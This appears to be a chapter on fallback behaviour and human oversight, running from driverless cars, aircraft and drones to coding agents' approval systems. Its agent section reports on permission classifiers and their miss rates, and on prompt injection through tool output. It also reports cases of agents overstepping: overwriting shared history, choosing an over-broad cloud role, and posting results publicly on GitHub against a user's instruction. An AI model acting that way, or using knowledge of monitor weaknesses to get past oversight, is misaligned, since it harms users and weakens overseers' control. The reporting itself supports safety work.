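Moving out of the lane is not always safer. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco alongside a car with a human driver. The other car hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but ran over her at almost 19 mph. It stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

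According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, filed in November 2023, the car moved the second time because its collision detection software classified the impact as a side collision, and the programmed response was to pull out of traffic instead of staying still. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise commissioned, published a more detailed analysis in January 2024. It found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and checked before moving.

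Both documents rely on Cruise's own data, and Cruise paid for the second. But their account is unfavorable to the company, which makes it more credible. The car performed the fallback its designers intended, which would have been reasonable after a scrape along the side.

The designers could have asked how often pulling over after a collision would be wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one in 1,000 stops in a live lane leads to a crash about as bad as dragging a person. Staying still is then the better choice if someone is under the car after more than one in 1,000 such collisions. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. That per-mile rate doesn't settle the question, because the car only has to choose between staying and moving after it has hit something.

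Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated the software so that they would remain stationary in such a case. A stationary car can still obstruct people, and San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases in 2023 in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. A stopped car can send its camera images to remote staff for review before it moves, but this only helps if it waits for an answer.

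### Run-time assurance

Cruise's car had to identify the event before it could choose the right response. Run-time assurance avoids part of that problem by checking only whether a simple response would still work. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

A Simplex system has two controllers. The complex controller, which might be a neural network or a newly written program, does the job well, but engineers can't prove that it is safe. The trusted controller does much less, perhaps only braking, and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A monitor keeps checking whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over, and switches to it at the last check where this is certain. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a similar arrangement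 in the Boeing 777, where a simpler flight controller based on the older 747's backs up a new one.

ASTM International's standard F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, sets out the method for aircraft. It calls the untrusted part the "complex function" and the trusted responses "recovery functions."

The switching rule can be worked out for a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. Let *v* be its speed, *a* the strongest acceleration the complex controller could command, *b* the braking that the trusted controller can rely on, and *t* the time between checks. If the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge, the worst it can do before the next check is accelerate for the whole interval. The car would then cover *vt* + *at*²/2 and reach a speed of *v* + *at*. Braking from that speed takes a further (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*). The monitor should therefore switch when the gap is no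 more than

*vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, braking of 5 and a check every half second, this comes to 10 + 0.25 + 44.1, or about 54 metres. The car could stop in 40 metres if it braked at once. The other 14 are needed because the untrusted controller can run until the next check.

| Case | Worst distance before the next check | Braking distance | Switch at |
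|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10.3 m | 44.1 m | 54 m |
| Check every 0.1 seconds | 2.0 m | 40.8 m | 43 m |
| Wet road, braking of 3 m/s² | 10.3 m | 73.5 m | 84 m |

The rule works whatever the complex controller does. If the gap is larger than the threshold now, the gap at the next check will still be long enough to stop in, and the monitor can decide again then. No one has to know why the complex controller is driving towards the obstacle. The controller may have a software error, or it may have been about to brake anyway.

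The guarantee depends on the monitor's assumptions, though. If it assumes braking of 5 m/s² on a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², it switches at 54 metres when the car needs about 67 to stop, and the car hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. The formula also ignores the delay before the brakes act and assumes that the obstacle stays still. Above all, the system has to detect the obstacle. If both controllers depend on a camera that has missed it, the monitor calculates the gap to something further away and treats it as safe.

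Returning control also takes care. In the example, half a second of braking slows the car to 17.5 metres per second and leaves a gap of about 45 metres, just above the threshold of about 43 metres at that speed. Under the rule, control would return immediately to the controller that had caused the problem, and could then pass back and forth at almost every check. Designers usually prevent this by requiring a larger margin before control returns, or by leaving the decision to a person.

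Recovery functions can also conflict. A drone may have one that keeps it inside its permitted area and another that keeps it away from other aircraft. If an aircraft approaches while the drone is near the edge of that area, the first could turn the drone toward the aircraft, and the second could turn it out of the area. Engineers have to rank the functions beforehand, and most would give priority to avoiding the aircraft.

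### When there is no safe state

All of these fallbacks depend on the machine being able to reach a safe state, and sometimes none exists. JPL accepts this for what Morgan calls critical events, which must happen at a particular time. During such an event, the fault response must put completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's own safety. Cassini had one chance in July 2004 to fire its engine and slow down enough for Saturn's gravity to capture it. If it had gone into safe mode and waited for instructions, it would have flown past the planet. The software therefore resumes a critical command sequence after the fault response finishes, but leaves an ordinary sequence cancelled.

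The right response to a fault can change within minutes. *State Machine Fault Protection for Autonomous Proximity Operations* (Schulte and Spencer, 2017) presents a design for a proposed mission in which an orbiter would catch a container of rock samples in orbit around Mars. Over the last 100 metres, the orbiter would have to finish or abort the capture without help, even after a fault. Schulte and Spencer divided the approach into zones, with responses that depend on the distance and the time left. At 100 metres the orbiter has room to back away, but in the last few metres a sudden manoeuvre might itself cause a collision. The design was preliminary, and Schulte and Spencer expected the zone boundaries to move.

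An airliner also can't stop and wait, so designers often make sure it can continue after a failure. Some aircraft that land automatically in fog have enough independent autopilot channels to finish the landing if one fails. If a channel fails above a set height, often 100 or 200 feet, the crew breaks off the approach. Below that height, the remaining channels complete the landing, because landing is usually safer by then than climbing away. Twin-engine airliners that cross oceans must follow routes that keep them close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within a set time on one engine.

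An aircraft in flight is in a safe state only while it can still fly a route to the ground. If it circles while its crew solves a problem, it is safe only while it has enough fuel to reach a runway. Sometimes no good route is left, as on United flight 232, and the remaining aim is to limit the harm. Some light aircraft carry a parachute for the whole airframe, and some drone operators plan to bring a failing drone down on empty ground. These measures make it rarer for an aircraft to run out of safe options, but they can't rule it out.

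### Drones that lose contact

The radio link between a drone and its pilot can fail at any time, so operators have to prepare for what engineers call a lost link whenever they fly. A typical consumer drone waits a few seconds, climbs to a preset height, flies back to where it took off, and lands. Many can be set to hover or land immediately instead. Returning home works well over open fields, but the drone may hit a mast if the preset height is too low. Landing immediately is sensible in an empty park but dangerous over a motorway.

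Returning also takes time. A drone 3 kilometres away that flies at 10 metres per second gets home in five minutes in still air. Against a wind of 5 metres per second it needs ten, so with eight minutes of battery left it would come down on the way. Some drones estimate the charge they need to get back and start for home when they have just enough. This is the same kind of switching rule as in the braking example, with battery charge in place of distance.

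Larger drones share the sky with other aircraft, so when one loses contact with its crew, a predictable route matters more than the shortest way back. Before the flight, its operators agree with air traffic control on the route and height it will fly and where it will circle while the crew tries to restore contact. In the US, the drone's transponder also sends a code, 7400, to show that it has lost its link. Controllers then know where the drone will go and can move other traffic out of its way.

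A machine's programmed response to losing contact with its operators can itself fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout unmanned helicopter lost contact with its operators in Maryland and did not return to base as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before they regained control about half an hour later. The Navy blamed a software fault.

In April 2006, the lost-link procedure of a US border patrol Predator B worked as written, but it needed a running engine and the engine had stopped. According to the NTSB, the pilot's console had locked up, so he switched control to the console next to it without first matching its levers to the positions of his own. One lever was in the fuel cutoff position, and the engine stopped. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. He cut the link so that the aircraft would start its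 lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until somebody restored contact. Without an engine it couldn't climb. It descended out of radio range and crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

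## Remote operators and fleets

The Predator B's pilot looked after one aircraft. Robotaxi companies have far more cars than remote staff, and a car contacts a person only when it can't handle a situation by itself. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The arrangement works as long as most cars need no help, but in San Francisco in December 2025, many needed it at once.

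### Remote assistance and remote driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that define two remote jobs, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time without being in the driver's seat. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal so that it can continue its trip, or tells it to fall back to a minimal risk condition, but does not drive.

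A remote driver has control authority, while a car advised by a remote assistant keeps that authority and decides what to do with the advice. Waymo says that its assistants don't steer or drive, and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car (Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*). According to a copy of a Verge story on TechYes (2026), that team can only prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, while Tesla's staff sometimes drive its cars remotely at up to 10 mph.

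Signal delay helps explain the low speeds. The Verge News reported that Waymo told a US senator the delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 mph a car covers more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, before counting the remote driver's reaction time. The same delay hardly matters to an assistant answering a question about a closed road.

The division is less clear when a car won't move without an answer. A robotaxi that stops at a junction and asks an assistant to confirm that it may cross is at the fifth of Sheridan and Verplank's levels, because it acts only with a person's approval. The car steers, but the assistant decides whether it crosses. If no assistant is free, nobody makes that decision and the car stays where it is.

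A car might also reject all of an assistant's recommendations, as Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. But the Office of Senator Markey, which investigated seven US companies, doubted that cars would always reject dangerous advice.

### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of busy operators follows from three quantities:

operators busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × hours per request

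Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends a help request once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. The 500 requests an hour add up to a little over four hours of work, so about four operators are busy on average. A company needs more than four on duty because requests bunch up by chance. If the requests are independent, a standard queueing formula shows that with ten operators on duty, only about one request in 100 has to wait.

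Large fleets benefit from sharing operators. By the same formula, a fleet of 100 cars needs three people to keep waits that rare, so ten separate fleets of that size would need 30. Sharing reduces staffing because when one car has trouble, another is usually running normally.

That benefit disappears when requests share a cause. If something makes every car ask ten times an hour, and each request now takes a minute, the formula gives about 167 busy operators. Requests become more frequent and take longer because the situation is unfamiliar to both the cars and the operators.

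The shortage can also stop most of the fleet. Suppose ten operators are on duty and each car waits in place until one of them answers. Together they can answer 600 one-minute requests an hour. Each car sends ten requests per hour of driving, so the operators can keep only 60 cars moving. The other 940 stand still, and each waits about an hour and a half for a one-minute answer. These figures are invented, but they show how a staffing plan with more than twice the capacity needed on a normal day can fail almost completely.

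Months of ordinary records give a good estimate of the average and the usual variation, but may not include a day on which every car has the same problem. Relying on these records alone resembles the mistake aircraft designers make when they multiply the failure probabilities of parts that share a weakness.

When each operator covers many machines, the time budget also includes the wait for an operator to become free. On most days this wait is close to zero, so designers can easily overlook it.

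### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

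Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some traffic signals were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for assistance rose far above normal, assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It did not explain the timing of the surge, though the sun had set shortly before.

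Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes cars held up by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the problem with dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks, and two cases in which emergency crews moved a car.

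*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, gives a harsher account. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. The calls totalled two and a half hours, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and firefighters at the substation that caused the power cut had to move another Waymo out of the way.

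SFMTA acknowledges that the city's records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and it believes busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. The city was also pressing for stricter regulation, while Waymo was defending its permit. But the two accounts agree on the central facts. The hotline figures are particularly damaging because the phone line was the emergency crews' way around the backlog, and the same cause had overloaded both the assistants and the people answering the phone.

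Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Suspending service prevents new trips but does not clear stuck cars. Smith observes that some Waymos were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also suspects that many companies in the industry sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, and that this makes delays worse than a staff shortage alone would.

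A dark signal was an anticipated off-nominal event for a single car, with a sensible response, but hundreds of cars responding this way together caused an event that Waymo had not prepared for. Smith also sees the jams as support for his stricter reading of "minimal risk condition". In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane while it waits for help, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 and not Level 4.

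The cars could still reach Waymo's staff. If the power cut had also taken down the mobile networks, cars that needed confirmation might have had no way to get it. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

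### What changed afterwards

Waymo mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. Its staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there need less confirmation. This is a better remedy than extra staff alone, since a company can't keep 160 people idle for a day like that. But it depends on whether somebody recognises the shared cause and whether engineers have already prepared a label for it. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no number, according to KQED.

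The state's utilities commission questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential but disclosed it three weeks later. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them.

The DMV's April rules address some of the same failures, although the DMV published a first draft in August 2024, long before the power cut. The parts about emergency crews implement a 2024 state law, while others widen the DMV's oversight and allow heavy driverless trucks. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know the car's situation. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that they must also direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The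 DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

Companies must also report each "immobilization", including whether several of their cars were stuck at once. According to the California State Assembly paper, the term covers a stop in a live lane only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it. Over 96 per cent of Waymo's stops on 20 December would not count, because the car drove on. Companies would not have to report a ten-minute wait for an assistant at a junction if the cars then drove on, however many were waiting there.

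Another jam occurred on 4 July 2026, within days of the 30-second rule taking effect. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks. The shared cause this time was a crowd, so a label for blackouts would not have helped. The mayor asked the state to make companies prove they can handle major events before they deploy.

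### One operator and a team of robots

Robotaxi assistants wait for requests, but an operator can also direct a team of robots and step in at will. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) studied this in 16 search-and-rescue exercises totaling ten hours. Ground robots, joined by drones in some runs, looked for ropes, drills, helmets and mannequins representing survivors.

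Four of the missions were earlier hour-long runs in Queensland caves, where operators steered robots directly for less than 4 per cent of the time, mostly to send them to unexplored areas. The other 12 formed a controlled experiment on a test course, with one operator and three or four robots per run. In six runs the operator could redirect or steer the robots. In the other six the operator could only confirm objects the robots reported, while safety staff walked behind with emergency stops.

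| | Operator could intervene | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | About 17,700 m² | About 15,900 m² |
| Average time to first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a reported object | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

Operators intervened mainly to send robots to areas likely to contain objects and to get them through places where they tended to go wrong. In one run without intervention, the robots got stuck at a narrow gap left by an obstacle, but an operator got the team past the same gap in the matching run. Runs with and without intervention scored about the same in routine conditions, so operators helped most when something unusual happened.

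The wait in the last row was longer with intervention. The robots' detectors produced many false alarms, so a person had to check every find, and operators who were directing robots got to those checks later. Practice may explain some of the difference, since each operator did the run with intervention first. The experiment also had only two operators, each with about 100 previous runs, and novices would probably do worse.

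### Ratios, request rates and drone rules

Published ratios of vehicles or robots to operators vary widely because the jobs differ. Waymo has 70 people for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each, though some of those cars are parked or charging at any time. Rødseth and Wennersberg describe a proposed control centre for ships in which each operator looks after at most six. Back-office staff take over incidents that the operator can't fix immediately, so the operator can keep attending to the other ships. Earlier research cited by Robinson and colleagues suggests that one person can handle four to eight partly autonomous robots.

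The ratio of remote staff to machines does not measure how often staff have to help. None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo has 70 assistants on duty around the clock, which amounts to about 700,000 minutes of work a week, and it provides more than 400,000 rides in that time. Its assistants therefore spend less than two minutes per ride on average, even if they are never idle. The true average is probably much lower, because keeping assistants fully occupied would cause long queues every day.

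A letter from the Office of Senator Markey cites an unnamed former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements, cases where the automated mode switches off, over more than 600,000 test miles in 2020. One anonymous account of a much older system is weak evidence about today's cars. California has since dropped disengagement reports, and their replacements don't cover requests for assistance, so outsiders still can't check the staffing calculation.

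US drone rules have traditionally avoided the problem by limiting each pilot to one aircraft at a time. Part 107, which covers small commercial drones, requires a waiver from the FAA to fly more than one at once or to fly beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal relies on highly automated aircraft and moves much of the responsibility from an individual pilot to the company, which would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators to oversee its flights. The final rules may differ.

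The staffing problem would be harder for drone fleets. A sudden storm or a loss of satellite navigation could affect every drone in an area within minutes, and a drone that waits in the air for the coordinator to respond uses up the battery it needs to land. Its automatic response therefore has to be good enough to finish the flight without the coordinator.

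## Software agents that ask for human approval

Software agents are programs in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, carries out a task by reading files, running commands and sending messages. An agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times in one afternoon, whereas a Waymo car asks a remote assistant for help only when it is unsure. Most published figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

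Software agents that ask for human approval run routine actions immediately, hold doubtful ones until a person approves them, and block forbidden ones. Developers use three methods to sort the actions, usually in combination: fixed lists of permissions, a separate classifier that judges each action, and the model's own decision to stop and ask.

Users can often choose how much to delegate. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes four approval modes in Google's Gemini CLI. In planning mode, the agent needs approval for its plan before going further. Another mode approves file edits but asks before running shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. YOLO mode approves everything.

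### Fixed lists of permissions

Claude Code's built-in list approves actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also approves edits inside the project folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies approving these edits on the grounds that users can review them through version control, software that records successive versions of a project. Users can add their own rules.

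A list is quick and predictable, but it usually matches the text of a command, which may not reveal what the command does. In an example from Wu, Chen and colleagues' *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete the files left over from an earlier build and rebuild the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make` in two projects. The command deletes only the leftover files in one project but also deletes the source code and its history in the other, because each project defines the steps behind "clean" in its own separate file.

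Lists also can't express many of the limits that people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. An automated count suggested that the built-in controls could enforce 16.6 per cent of these rules, but a check against human labels showed that this figure was too high. For example, permission patterns can't enforce "never commit secrets" because they don't inspect the content of files.

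Users may also make their lists of pre-approved commands too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves shell commands in advance. It adds that 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It does not make clear whether the last two percentages are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule.

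### A classifier in place of the person

In auto mode, Claude Code sends actions its lists don't settle to a second language model, which decides whether they may run. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the agent's tool output, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

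The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons before it decides. If that check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check cut the false blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 9 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later in each of these cases, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

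In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but allowed the action on too little evidence that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning tidy a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates in harder tests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear target or scope. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 per cent of those that exceeded the user's authorisation. Over a third of the 253 were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose.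 Anthropic has changed the classifier since the paper was published in April 2026.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Not measured | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | Not measured | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured | Anthropic |
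| 160 actions on ambiguous requests that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% | Ji and colleagues |

Wu and colleagues tested whether classifiers fail because they are too lenient or because they lack information. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks.

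Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. It gives a language model a short report of what changed, then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 7.8 per cent, and Caper blocked only 1 per cent of their safe twins. Without the report, the same model saw only text. It blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins and still let through harm in 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks.

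The researchers designed Caper and this set of tasks, and they ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from another group's benchmark, where harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks under auto mode and 6.7 per cent under Caper. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a sent email, so it has to keep the network closed during the trial run.

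### When the agent stops by itself

An agent can also decide to ask the user for input. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it.

Another sample covered 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and its next stop. The agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21 per cent), to clarify a vague request (13 per cent) and to obtain missing passwords or access (12 per cent). Only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval before acting. Most stops therefore concerned preferences or missing information, so they are weak evidence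 that an agent will stop before doing something harmful.

An agent that misreads its instructions may detect no uncertainty and therefore not ask. The study did not measure how often the agent failed to stop when it should have, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study relied on Claude to classify the sessions because privacy rules kept researchers from reading them.

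Wu and colleagues provide some independent evidence on how well an agent judges its own work. One system they tested, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and leaves it to undo mistakes. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs. Of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm.

### What people do with the prompts

If the agent asks about everything else, its user has to review each command. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97 per cent. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because a careful user would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were safe.

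Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so people protecting their own work would probably do better, but they seem unlikely to reach 89 per cent.

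Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because a model graded the harm, users chose their own mode, and the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that mode's rate would be lower even if it prevented no harm.

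Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose over the same range of experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

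That interpretation is reasonable, but there are others. Experienced users may set harder tasks, and people who have reached 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing context or corrected the agent, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they supply context or correct the agent in about three turns out of 100.

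### The user's intent as the boundary

A coding agent has no list of permitted conditions comparable to an automated car's operational design domain or an aircraft's flight envelope, because the same command can be right for one request and wrong for another. Deleting a folder is nominal if the user asked for it, but off-nominal if the agent just thought the folder was in the way. NASA's draft handbook defines "nominal" as intended and acceptable. This suits agents better than a definition based on written requirements, since the user has usually written only a sentence or two.

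Developers can set some limits in advance. Auto mode lets users list the services and storage that count as their own, and by default it trusts only the current project. It also has more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion or switching off logs. These lists can define where the agent may act, but the classifier still has to infer what the user authorised. In one case Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The user had asked for a job to be cancelled, but that one might have belonged to someone else.

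The agent may also choose a much broader means than the task needs. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it selected a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role did not match the request.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that received conflicting instructions. An OpenAI user told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model posted them publicly on GitHub.

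### Actions that are harmful only in sequence

An action that is normal by itself can be abnormal as part of a sequence. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why customers complain. The agent reads the customer database, as the task requires, saves an extract in the project folder, and uploads the project, as it does after every task. If the project is public, these three routine steps publish the customers' data. Auto mode now checks whether an upload's destination is public, which would help here, but engineers had to anticipate this kind of mistake to add the check.

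In 2026, OpenAI found unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed in an internal model built to work alone for long periods, and paused the model's limited internal use. It then added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is overstepping a user's limits or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

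OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. It gave no numbers, and a replayed model does not always repeat what it did before. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember helped them follow those instructions. If an agent forgets a limit its user set three hours earlier, a monitor that checks only the latest action may not catch the violation.

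Longer sessions also give a classifier more chances to fail. If it misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions, and the misses are independent, an agent that attempts five in a session has about a 60 per cent chance of completing at least one. False blocks also accumulate. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that attempts nothing dangerous would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average.

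### Reviewing only the exceptions

These results fairly strongly support letting the machine approve routine actions and sending only exceptions to a person. The testers became less attentive as prompts accumulated, and a task that runs overnight can't wait for someone to approve each command. People also seem to engage more when the question is worth their time. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3 per cent of individual prompts, although some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger. Anthropic therefore argues against rules that would make people approve every action. The question matters for laws such as the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Anthropic sells such an agent, so it benefits from fewer interruptions.

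The argument against this arrangement is that it recreates the supervision problem Bainbridge described, in which people lose track of work they only monitor. A user who returns after three hours has to judge an ambiguous action without having followed the steps that led to it. The request may also be a false alarm. At the rates above, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about five blocks in six would be mistaken. The user never hears about the dangerous actions the classifier approves.

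Fewer prompts may not make people much better at judging the ones that remain. Even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. None of these studies measured how well people judge a rare request after a long absence, as exception-only review requires.

Unlike a moving car, a software agent can usually wait indefinitely for a human to answer. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, nobody is there to answer, so it ends the session after too many of its actions are blocked. Stopping is often safe, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable.

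Reviewing only exceptions seems better than approving every command when mistakes are easy to reverse, as they appear to be for most actions. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Prior approval is still worth the delay for actions that are hard to reverse, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. Some actions are better blocked outright. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

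Approval prompts could also be more informative. In one task from Wu and colleagues, the command to approve was just `./tool`, while the report of its effects showed that it would replace a source file with a one-line comment. They gave such reports to a language model, not to people, but a tired user would probably find the command easier to refuse after seeing the report.

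## Who is held responsible for the outcome

When a user approves `./tool` without knowing that it will overwrite a source file, the user makes the final decision, but the agent chose the command and the prompt didn't show its effect. If the file matters, someone has to be held responsible for the loss, as with a car crash or a spoiled batch in a factory. Some recent laws tie responsibility to control, so a person is responsible for the machine only from a stated moment. What happens just before and after that moment therefore matters a great deal.

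### Britain: immunity until the handover ends

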